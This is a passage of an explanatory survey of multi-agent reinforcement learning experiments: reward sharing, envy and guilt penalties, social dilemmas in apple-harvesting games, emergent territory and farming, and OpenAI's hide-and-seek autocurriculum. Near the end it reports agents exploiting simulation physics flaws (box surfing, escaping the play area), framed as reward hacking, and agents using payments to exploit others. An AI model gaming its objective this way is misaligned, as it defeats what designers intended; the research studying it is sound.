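The same researchers also tested the penalties in simpler two-player games, where the agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the button destroyed the richer player's uneaten apples. Agents with the ordinary reward never pressed it, but envious agents did, although it brought them no apples. In another, guilty agents gave some of their own apples to the other player. Because the agents had nothing else to gain, these games show the effect of the penalties more clearly than Harvest does.

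### A target for the division of rewards

Social value orientation, an idea from psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent receives 3 and the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. If all receive the same, it is 45°, and if the agent alone receives nothing, it is 90°. The experimenters gave each agent a target angle θ* and the reward

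U = r − k|θ* − θ|

where *k* sets how much the target counts. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all receive the same.

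| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target of 45° hardly raised the harvest, even though it sounds cooperative. This may be because the formula contains only the ratio of rewards, so five agents that strip an orchard at the same rate meet the target exactly. The altruists earned much more reward in total, but a few of them received most of it. Each altruist's penalty is smallest when others eat and it does not, and the populations settled into many agents that supported the harvest and a few that consumed it.

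McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because the mixed populations had higher median rewards. Their design does not fully separate diversity from the average target. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population's success there could come from the angle itself. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the difference was small compared with the variation between populations. They also chose the *k* that worked best for altruists, which may have put the other groups at a disadvantage.

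Within two of the successful mixed populations, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, stayed further from other agents and cleared more waste. These agents all played the same game at the same time, so this is good evidence that each agent's reward rule affected its behavior.

### How much sharing is enough

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured more exactly how much weight an agent's reward has to give to others. They trained groups of seven agents on individual rewards until the agents behaved selfishly, then raised the shared portion step by step, with five runs for each game. In Commons Harvest, another version of Harvest, the average total was 295 when another agent's apple counted for a third as much as one's own (*w* = 1/3). It rose to 540 at *w* = 2/5, and more sharing brought no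 further gain. In Clean Up, they found the threshold to be between 2/5 and 1/2.

These thresholds depend partly on the agents' history. When Willis and colleagues started instead with agents that had never played with others, the groups learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. Groups that have already learned to overharvest seem to need a stronger incentive to cooperate than groups that have not.

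Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, varied *w* from 0 to 1 across nine games. In Coop Mining, an agent can dig iron alone or join others to dig more valuable gold, and in Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when one agent gives it to another. Four of the games gave these average total rewards:

| Game | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
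| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In all nine games, agents did better with some sharing than with none, which confirms the main finding of the older studies. The best amount of sharing varied widely between games. In Clean Up, groups with full sharing earned only about half as much as groups with half sharing (*w* = 0.5). A group that optimised the team reward perfectly could not do worse than one trained with half sharing, so the shortfall must come from the learning process. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents struggled to learn which actions had earned the team reward, and that some idled while others worked. They did not test these explanations separately.

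They also repeated the experiment with target angles. In the open version of Commons Harvest, selfish agents collected 80, agents with a 45° target collected 68, and altruists collected 255. The 45° target was therefore also weak in a second implementation, which used a different learning algorithm.

Most of these methods give every agent access to the others' rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that access. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then applied the same predictor to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. Agents that used these estimates in the formulas for guilt, envy and social value orientation still learned to cooperate in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a game called Escape Room. In the main experiments, all agents had the same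 reward function, which makes such estimates easier to get right.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, as with the altruists of 2020. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but one agent got nearly all the extra. A group can therefore have a high total even when some agents do the work and others collect the apples. When the researchers added a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents in Escape Room began to take turns at the job that lowered their own reward.

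### Rewards that come from other agents

In all these experiments, the designers decided how much one agent's success counted for another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let the agents decide part of this themselves. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate network, the incentive function, which gives the other agents rewards based on what they do. An agent's policy learns from the game's reward plus the rewards the other agents give it.

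The payer trains its incentive function over two episodes. After the first, the recipients update their policies using the payments they received, and all the agents play again. The payer then calculates how a small change in its payments would have changed the recipients' updated policies, and how that would have changed its own reward from the game. It adjusts its incentive function to raise this reward minus a penalty for the payments.

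In the two-player Escape Room, an agent that leaves through a door receives 10, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary agents stayed where they were or headed for the door, and their totals were negative. A reward of more than 1 from the other agent makes pulling the lever worthwhile. With incentive functions, one agent learned to pull the lever and the other to reward it for doing so, and their total came close to the maximum of 9. Yang and colleagues also tried giving ordinary agents a "give reward" action. This worked in some runs and failed in others, because giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, while the standard algorithm credits an action only with what follows in the same episode.

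In a small version of Cleanup, one agent became a full-time cleaner, while the other collected almost all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. The cleaner thus cleaned largely because the collector rewarded it, and the collector did so to get apples. To see what the collector rewarded, the experimenters paired it at intervals with scripted partners. For much of training, it gave more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it no longer had to distinguish the two.

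Payments can also benefit the payer at the group's expense. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that could pay each other through incentive functions learned to cooperate, for a joint reward of about −2. When only one agent could pay, it induced the other to cooperate while defecting itself, and the joint reward fell to about −3. Yang and colleagues warn that agents could misuse incentive functions to exploit others, and leave open how to prevent this.

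### Separating the incentive from the learning

Changing the reward can alter which behaviour brings the most reward or how easily agents discover it, and these two effects are easy to confuse. In the game Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, split among all five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones leads the others to eat more of them too and gets more reward in the long run. Ordinary agents failed to find this policy, though it was the best one for their own reward, and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, which looks like selfishness. Willis and colleagues found that agents discovered the policy without any reward sharing if they began alone, where a green mushroom gives an agent twice as much as a red one, and met other players gradually. Adding shared rewards then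 slightly lowered the total reward.

Such cases are harder to recognise with few runs. McKee and colleagues trained four populations per condition, and Yang and colleagues ran Cleanup five times, compared with 20 for their simpler games. Averages over so few runs can mislead when groups tend either to cooperate or to collapse. At one of the lower levels of sharing in Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues measured an average total of 208 with a standard deviation of 231, so a typical run may have been far from the average.

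The games are also small grids with a handful of agents, and the experimenters mostly tested agents in the game they had trained in. Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on team reward with agents trained on individual reward, with no further learning. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the team-trained agents kept leaving apples to regrow even when a selfish agent stripped the patches and their restraint no longer benefited them. One selfish agent was enough to severely reduce the others' harvest. The team-trained agents may have learned to seek a large group harvest, or only to leave a few apples in each patch. An experimenter could begin to distinguish these possibilities by moving the agents to an orchard where apples never regrow. An agent that sought a large harvest, and could see that nothing was growing back, would pick every apple because any left behind would be wasted.

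## Experiments that change scarcity and keep the reward

An agent rewarded only for its own apples should benefit from disabling a rival when apples are scarce, but not when there are enough for all. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind tested this by keeping the reward at 1 point per apple and varying the supply of apples, the length of time an agent could disable a rival, and the map layout.

### What makes a game a social dilemma

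Leibo's team began with a standard definition for games in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (for "temptation") and the cooperator S (for "sucker"). As Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set it out, the game is a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

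| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R > P | Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect |
| R > S | A cooperator does better with a cooperating partner |
| 2R > T + S | Steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being the victim |
| T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both | At least one motive for defecting exists |

The Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 5 has T = 0, R = −1, P = −3 and S = −5, so it meets all the conditions and contains both greed and fear. Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, contains only greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator but does worst when both defect. Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, contains only fear, because a player should cooperate if its partner will, and its only reason to defect is the risk that the partner defects.

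No single move in a game of a thousand steps amounts to cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues applied these labels to whole policies. They trained agents under different conditions, measured a behaviour such as how often the agents attacked, and classed the policies at one extreme as cooperative and those at the other as defecting. They then played these policies against each other and averaged the rewards to estimate R, P, S and T. If the estimates meet the conditions in the table, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

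### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a small map. Each apple gives 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent tagged twice by the beam leaves the game for a set time. Neither agent receives any reward or penalty for tagging or being tagged, so the only benefit of tagging a rival is the chance to collect apples without competition.

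A small calculation shows when tagging should increase an agent's reward. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every five steps, and new apples appear at that same rate. Two agents sharing them get 0.1 apples per step each, while an agent on its own gets 0.2. If chasing and aiming take ten steps, the tagging agent misses 1 apple. A time-out of 25 steps more than makes up for this by giving it 2.5 extra apples, but a time-out of 5 steps gives it only 0.5. If apples appear twice as fast, each agent already picks as many as it can, so tagging gains nothing, however long the time-out lasts.

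The trained agents followed this pattern. After 40 million steps, they fired the beam more often where apples grew back slowly or time-outs were long. Most of the differences appeared early in training. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more. The reward was the same throughout, so these differences are good evidence that agents learned tagging as an instrumental goal, and learned it more strongly when it brought them more apples.

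When Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs, most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed was one reason to be aggressive, because an aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Fear was another, because two aggressive agents tended to take turns tagging each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none.

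### Wolfpack and the way agents learn

The same researchers also built a hunting game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, with a bonus if both are there. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus or the capture radius was larger. Some learned to find each other first and then hunt as a pair, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Because the bonus and the radius determine who receives how much, they are strictly part of the reward rule, so Wolfpack does not test scarcity.

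Its main use is as a comparison with Gathering. In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the games the same and changed how the agents learned:

| Change to the agents | Tagging in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Agents that gave later rewards more weight tagged more often, probably because tagging brings reward only later, through apples collected while the rival is away. Even these agents did not learn to tag when apples were very abundant. A larger store of experience gave agents more examples of their opponent's behaviour, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helped them more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

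Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple-gathering game and more cooperative in the hunting game. In both games, a larger network made the harder policy easier to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. The payoff matrix cannot show this difference between the games, because both can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma.

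### A commons that can collapse

Apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents left nearby. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples remained within two squares. The chance fell to 5% with three or four nearby, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If the agents took every apple in a patch, none grew back there for the rest of the episode.

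This commons game is the original version of Harvest. Its beam removed the target from play for 25 steps without changing either agent's reward. In the later version that Hughes and colleagues used to study inequity aversion, the beam directly reduced the target's reward.

An agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest at a rate that the apples could sustain. With a group, a single agent's reward no longer gives a good picture of what is happening, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

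| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples collected by the whole group per step |
| Equality | How evenly the agents' totals match, with 1 for identical totals |
| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play, and not in a time-out, at each step |

For equality, they subtracted the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 1:

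E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent *i*. The score is 1 if two agents collect 5 apples each, and about 0.61 if they collect 8 and 1. Sustainability is the average collection time, which shows whether a harvest lasts. If the apples run out halfway through a 1,000-step episode, it cannot exceed 500.

Training went through three phases. In the first, agents moved at random and picked any apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, the group's harvest was near its peak, and agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit.

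From about episode 900, the agents were good enough at finding apples to destroy the supply, stripping the map about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. Agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were very scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began to tag when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their levels before the collapse. The apples had time to grow back because some agents were always in time-outs and fewer were harvesting at once, not because the agents had learned to restrain themselves for the group's sake. In a separate run, the researchers disabled tagging and sustainability ended up much lower, which supports this explanation.

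Agents also tagged more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues measured the incentives by mixing taggers and non-taggers in varying proportions. After 3,000 training episodes, a tagger collected more than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to tag. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents did not tag.

### One agent with a beam

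An agent that could keep others away from part of the map could save apples there for itself. Doing so requires some advantage, so Perolat and colleagues trained groups of twelve in which only one agent could tag. They used a large map without inner walls and repeated the experiment with different random starting conditions.

The agent with the beam learned to control an area. In one typical episode, it kept the others out of the lower left corner. It covered less of the map than the other eleven agents and collected more apples. Inside its area, it generally left enough apples on the trees for more to grow, while the others used up the apples on most of the rest of the map.

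Agents get no reward for holding territory, but an uneaten apple is more valuable to an agent that can keep others away from it. Suppose that leaving one apple would allow ten more to grow over the rest of the episode. If twelve agents have an equal chance of picking each of those ten, the agent that leaves the apple can expect only 10/12, or about 0.83, and does better to eat it now for 1. An agent that can keep the others out gets all ten, so it has a reason to leave apples uneaten. Having more apples in its area then gives it more reason to guard the area.

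This resembles private property in one important respect, because the agent that holds back from picking apples also gets the ones that regrow. But the agent controlled the area only by removing others from play. There is no evidence in the experiment that the other eleven recognised a boundary or would have left the apples alone if the beam had stopped working. The experiment's design also makes it impossible to tell how much of the agent's larger harvest came from having fewer rivals nearby and how much from leaving apples to regrow.

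Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and changed the walls instead. On maps divided into regions with a single entrance each, rewards became much less equal, because the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared if the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if apples in one region grew closer together and so came back faster. Extra entrances or open ground removed the advantage of learning first. Three of the maps differed only in their walls, so the difference in equality between them came from how easily an agent could block access.

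### Wanting territory, or wanting apples

The agent with the beam may have kept others out because doing so brought it more apples, and training strengthened whatever behavior did that. This explanation is simpler than saying the agent wanted territory, and the two lead to different predictions when guarding no longer brings more apples.

The behavior agents learned in different conditions fits the simpler explanation. They tagged less in Gathering when apples were abundant, and in the commons game they gave up tagging during the early period of plenty. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes five training runs of another foraging game, in which agents could trade two kinds of resource. In one run, an agent learned to regularly drop some of its surplus food to lure a third agent away from its trading partner. When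 the experimenters took control of the first agent and stopped it from dropping the food, the third agent moved into a space where the other two could have traded. Giving up some food evidently reduced the first agent's reward less than losing the trade would have. This happened in only one run, but it shows that agents can learn to give up resources as readily as to guard them when that brings more reward.

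These results explain how guarding can arise without any built-in desire for territory, but they don't show what goal an agent has once it has learned to guard. Holding an area and getting apples went together for thousands of episodes, so the agent may have learned either one as its goal. Perolat and colleagues could have tested this by stopping the agent's training and placing it on a map with unlimited apples, but they do not report such a test.

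Some later tests change the rivals instead. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes one in which fourteen trained agents meet two unfamiliar agents that fire often and harvest unsustainably. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a version for walled maps, in which two agents start inside an apple-growing area and have to defend both entrances together. These tests can show whether guarding works against strangers, but they can't distinguish an agent that seeks territory from one that seeks only apples, because keeping strangers out still protects the apples and both agents would do it.

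### The collapse is easier to reproduce than the recovery

Later researchers have repeatedly seen self-interested agents exhaust the apples, but they have had less success reproducing the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both the exhaustion and the recovery with a Deep Q-Network, the algorithm that Perolat and colleagues had used. When they kept the rewards the same but switched to PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent experience, the agents overharvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings.

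Caftory and colleagues suggest that memory explains the difference. A Deep Q-Network learns from a store of past experience, which may include episodes from before the collapse. PPO agents learn from new experience, which contains few examples of other behavior once they all harvest greedily. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu (2026) used Deep Q-Networks in *Gossip Agents* and saw no recovery either. Averaged over ten runs, the harvest in groups of ten agents rewarded only for apples peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training and then fell to about 50, while the average collection time fell from about step 480 to step 260. Training continued past 5,000 episodes, well after the 2017 agents had begun to recover. These agents could also put each other in time-outs, and did so more than agents in the same study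 whose reward also depended on their reputation, but the supply still collapsed. Wu's agents saw only five squares in each direction, whereas those of Perolat and colleagues saw twenty squares ahead. Their shorter view may have made it harder to control an area, but neither study varied the field of view.

Walls have not reliably produced sustainable territories either. Guo and colleagues trained seven agents with PPO on an open map, a map with two single-entrance rooms, and a map whose rooms had two entrances each. Here *w* is again the value of another agent's apple relative to one's own:

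| Map | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 420 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 338 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 342 |

When agents received only their own rewards, the rooms made almost no difference to the total harvest. Once they also received a modest share of each other's rewards, they did much better in rooms than in the open, and better still when a room had only one entrance. Walls can also protect apples when no agent guards them. The lone selfish agent ruined the harvest of team-trained agents on the open map, but it did much less damage on the map with single-entrance rooms because it had to find its way into the second room after stripping the first.

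Several differences might explain why no profitable private territories appeared at *w* = 0. Apples regrew more slowly than in 2017, with a maximum chance of 2.5% per step instead of 10%. Tagged agents reappeared elsewhere on the map, and the agents learned with PPO. The evidence that scarcity encourages tagging is therefore stronger than the evidence that tagging will eventually save a commons. The recovery seems to depend on details of the game and the learning algorithm whose effects nobody has yet fully separated.

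### Scarcity can also lead to farming

Scarcity may lead agents to increase the food supply, if they can, instead of fighting over what there is. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in a world with two edible plants. One was a wild plant that gave a small reward and grew without help. The other gave a larger reward but did poorly unless agents removed the weeds around it, and it grew better if they brought it water. The researchers kept these rewards the same and varied how fast the wild plant grew and how much weight agents gave to later rewards.

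Agents learned to weed, water and spread seeds, and moved around less, when wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to the future. When wild food was plentiful, they kept foraging, even though farming could have earned them more. Hamon and colleagues think foraging was already good enough to make it hard for agents to discover the first steps towards farming, which reduce reward in the short term.

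The researchers then changed the supply of wild food during training. Agents that began with plenty of it foraged until it became scarce, then took up farming and kept farming after the wild food returned. So two groups with the same reward and the same current supply of food can behave differently because of what they learned earlier. Farming may still have brought the agents the larger reward, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that they had come to prefer farming for its own sake.

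Competition also limited farming, because any agent could eat a crop that another had tended. In groups of more than about five, too many agents did this for farming to take hold. When agents kept their positions from one episode to the next, the limit rose to about ten. Farming spread in still larger groups when the researchers let agents with high rewards produce copies of themselves that inherited their policies. Agents that ate others' crops could be copied under the same rule, but farming still grew as the population rose to the simulation's limit of 32.

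## Large-scale training of competing teams

In the apple games, researchers changed the payoffs or the food supply and observed how the agents' behaviour changed. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran much larger projects in which agents on two competing sides practised for up to hundreds of millions of games. In the best-known project, a game of hide-and-seek, the reward rule never changed, but the agents kept learning new ways to use the objects around them.

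### How a fixed reward produces new tasks

An opponent that keeps improving can give an agent new instrumental goals even though the reward function stays the same.

Suppose hiders receive +1 for each step in which nobody sees them and −1 for each step in which somebody does, and they have learned to shut themselves inside a fort. If the seekers can only run around outside, dragging a nearby ramp away takes time and earns the hiders nothing. Now suppose the seekers learn to climb the ramp and get into the fort with 50 steps left. The hiders then receive −1 instead of +1 on each of those steps, so they would score 100 points more by dragging the ramp away beforehand. Moving ramps has become an instrumental goal for the hiders because the seekers learned to use them. If the seekers then find another way in, the hiders have another problem to solve. A sequence of tasks that competing learners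 create for each other in this way is called an autocurriculum.

Self-play also keeps the tasks at about the right difficulty. A beginner plays other beginners, so it wins some games and loses others, and it can learn from the difference between the wins and the losses.

An agent can learn to beat its latest opponent without becoming better overall. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained simulated football teams in various ways and found three whose results formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Team A won or drew 60% of its games against B, B won or drew 71% against C, and C won or drew 65% against A.

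Training agents against older versions of their opponents helps prevent such cycles. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues tested this with simulated sumo wrestlers in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They trained human-shaped wrestlers under four schemes for choosing opponents, then matched them against each other. Wrestlers that had faced only the newest version of their opponent won 25% of their bouts, while those whose opponents came from anywhere in the latter half of the training history won 63%. OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues' system for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest policy and 20% against older ones.

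### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated space with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move around, drag objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Each agent's reward depends on its whole team. While all the hiders are out of sight, each hider receives +1 per step and each seeker −1. If a seeker can see any hider, the signs are reversed. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects, and nobody receives any reward. An agent that strays too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres across, receives −10.

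The agents went through six stages:

| Stage | Games played so far | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers drag ramps to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
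| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort and jump in |
| Surf defence | Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes and ramps before building |

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the study, Baker and colleagues report that agents reached the fourth stage after 132 million games, which took 34 hours of training.

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Seekers could not move a locked ramp, but they could still climb it. They learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, and step onto the box. An agent in this simulation can move itself even when it is not touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it, so the seekers could ride the box across the floor.

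The hiders responded by trying to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that hiders divided the work. The effect is modest, since members of a team of three each locked, on average, less than half as many boxes as a hider working alone, though teams may also have run out of boxes to lock. One or two hiders often didn't have time to lock everything, which is probably why the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered this defence.

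The published curves average three training runs. The agents normally shared one network, but they still reached all six stages when each had its own, though more slowly. The agents never reached ramp defence when Baker and colleagues processed much less experience in each update. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, and a single hider facing a single seeker reached only two. In some versions of the one-on-one game, the hider carried a box around as a shield. An autocurriculum therefore depends on the environment as well as on competition. Baker and colleagues expect no further stages in this game, because the agents have few strategies left to find.

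### Did tool use have an incentive?

In its post about the study, OpenAI states that there were "no explicit incentives for agents to interact with objects in the environment". The reward function indeed has no term for touching a box or building a fort, but the reward depends on what the seekers see, and a box can block their view. The hiders therefore had an incentive to control the boxes, just as an agent rewarded for its own score has an incentive to stop a rival from moving when apples are scarce. The agents learned how boxes work by trial and error, with no reward for the learning itself.

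Several of the designers' choices also made tool use easier to learn. They grouped the agents into teams with opposed rewards, gave the hiders 96 steps to build undisturbed, and made at least three of the boxes long, which made them useful as walls. Baker and colleagues found that changing the minimum number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase how much practice the agents needed.

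With team locking, either side could use any box at the start of a game. Once a hider locked one, its teammates could still unlock and move it, but the seekers could not move it unless a hider released it. The seekers had to stand still during the preparation phase, so the hiders always had the first chance to lock objects. With individual locks, a hider presumably could not unlock a box that a teammate had left in the wrong place, which might explain the slower learning.

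A locked box is closer to property than anything in the apple games, where an agent had to keep driving others away with a beam. But the software enforced the lock, so seekers never had to choose whether to leave a locked box alone. Their behaviour therefore cannot show whether they treated it as belonging to somebody else.

A simpler version of the game had a room with one or two doors and a ramp that agents could not lock. The hiders dragged the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes. Hiders in the two versions learned different ways of denying the seekers a ramp. Because they trained separately, this shows what the reward favoured in each setting, but not that any single hider had learned a general goal of keeping ramps from seekers.

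Baker and colleagues also changed the reward. In one variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food, but only while all of them were hidden. They learned to build their fort around the food. In another, whenever a hider ate a piece of food, a new piece appeared elsewhere in a central area. The hiders learned to enclose the whole area when its sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The larger fort may have been too difficult to build, or the hiders may not have discovered it during training.

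In the food protection game, every time a seeker collected food, each seeker received +3 and each hider received −3. The hiders could gain nothing from the food, and their only task was to keep the seekers from it. They learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, and then wall them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

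Trapping the two seekers was a good solution for the hiders under this reward, because it took far less building than enclosing 50 pieces of scattered food. Harming the seekers was already part of the objective, as in the rivalrous rule for apples, and the preparation phase made the seekers easy to move. Baker and colleagues repeated the experiment with different penalties for hiders that went near the walls. The hiders trapped the seekers every time, though the practice they needed varied fourfold. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers from a distance.

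In the main game, some agents also exploited flaws in the physics. Some hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes, and others took advantage of small inaccuracies in the simulation. Box surfing also fits the definition of reward hacking, since the designers had not intended seekers to move boxes while standing on them. Yet seekers earn the same reward for surfing into a fort as for climbing in by a ramp, because both put the hiders in view. Whether a strategy counts as clever tool use or as an exploit therefore depends on what the designers intended.

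### What the agents carried into other tasks

If hundreds of millions of games had given the hiders a general tendency to build shelters, it would probably help them in other building tasks. Baker and colleagues trained agents on each of five new tasks, comparing agents from hide-and-seek with untrained networks and with agents that had earlier received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

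| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained networks, but slightly slower to reach it |

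The last result is the most surprising because these agents had built forts for most of their training. First-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use boxes, also did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Memory and navigation did improve with practice. On the first task, sixth-stage agents scored 20% higher than first-stage agents.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse them easily. This is weak evidence against a drive to build shelters that carries over to other settings, because the researchers reset the final layer of each network to random values before the new training, which may have removed such a tendency along with the skills. The new tasks also had their own rewards, so they measured how quickly the agents could learn something new. Testing what a hider was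 trying to achieve would require putting it in a room without seekers and leaving its network unchanged. If it still built a fort, it might have learned to seek enclosure for its own sake, or simply to repeat a routine that had always brought reward.

### Phasing out a reward for standing up

Hide-and-seek could use one reward throughout training because even agents that move randomly sometimes stay out of sight or spot a hider. A simulated wrestler that moves randomly falls over, so Bansal and colleagues began with a shaping reward and later removed it.

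"Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition" describes four contests between two agents with bodies like a human or a four-legged ant. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a ring. The winner receives 1,000, the loser receives −1,000, and after a draw both receive −1,000. The game is therefore not quite zero-sum, because two agents that avoid each other both score as if they had lost.

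At step *t*, the reward was

rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R

where sₜ is the shaping reward and R is the result of the contest, which arrives only at the last step. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. For a human-shaped wrestler, the shaping reward included 5 points for each step on its feet, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and costs for effort and impacts.

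For comparison, the researchers also trained agents that received both rewards throughout. The wrestlers in this group learned to stand up and move towards the centre of the ring, and did little else. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker learned to carry the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend. Agents trained mostly on results beat the agents in this group by a clear margin.

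We can see why by working out the value of an attack, using the bonus for standing and leaving out the other shaping terms. Bansal and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995. Suppose that an attack ends a bout after 50 steps, with either a win or a loss, and that a bout without an attack ends in a draw after 500 steps:

| Outcome | Result only | Result plus 5 per step for standing |
|---|---|---|
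| Win after 50 steps | 778 | 1,000 |
| Loss after 50 steps | −778 | −557 |
| Draw after 500 steps | −82 | 837 |

If only the result counts, attacking is better than waiting when the chance of winning is above about 45%, so two equal wrestlers both have a reason to attack. With a permanent bonus for standing, the chance has to be about 90%, because a draw is then almost as good as a win.

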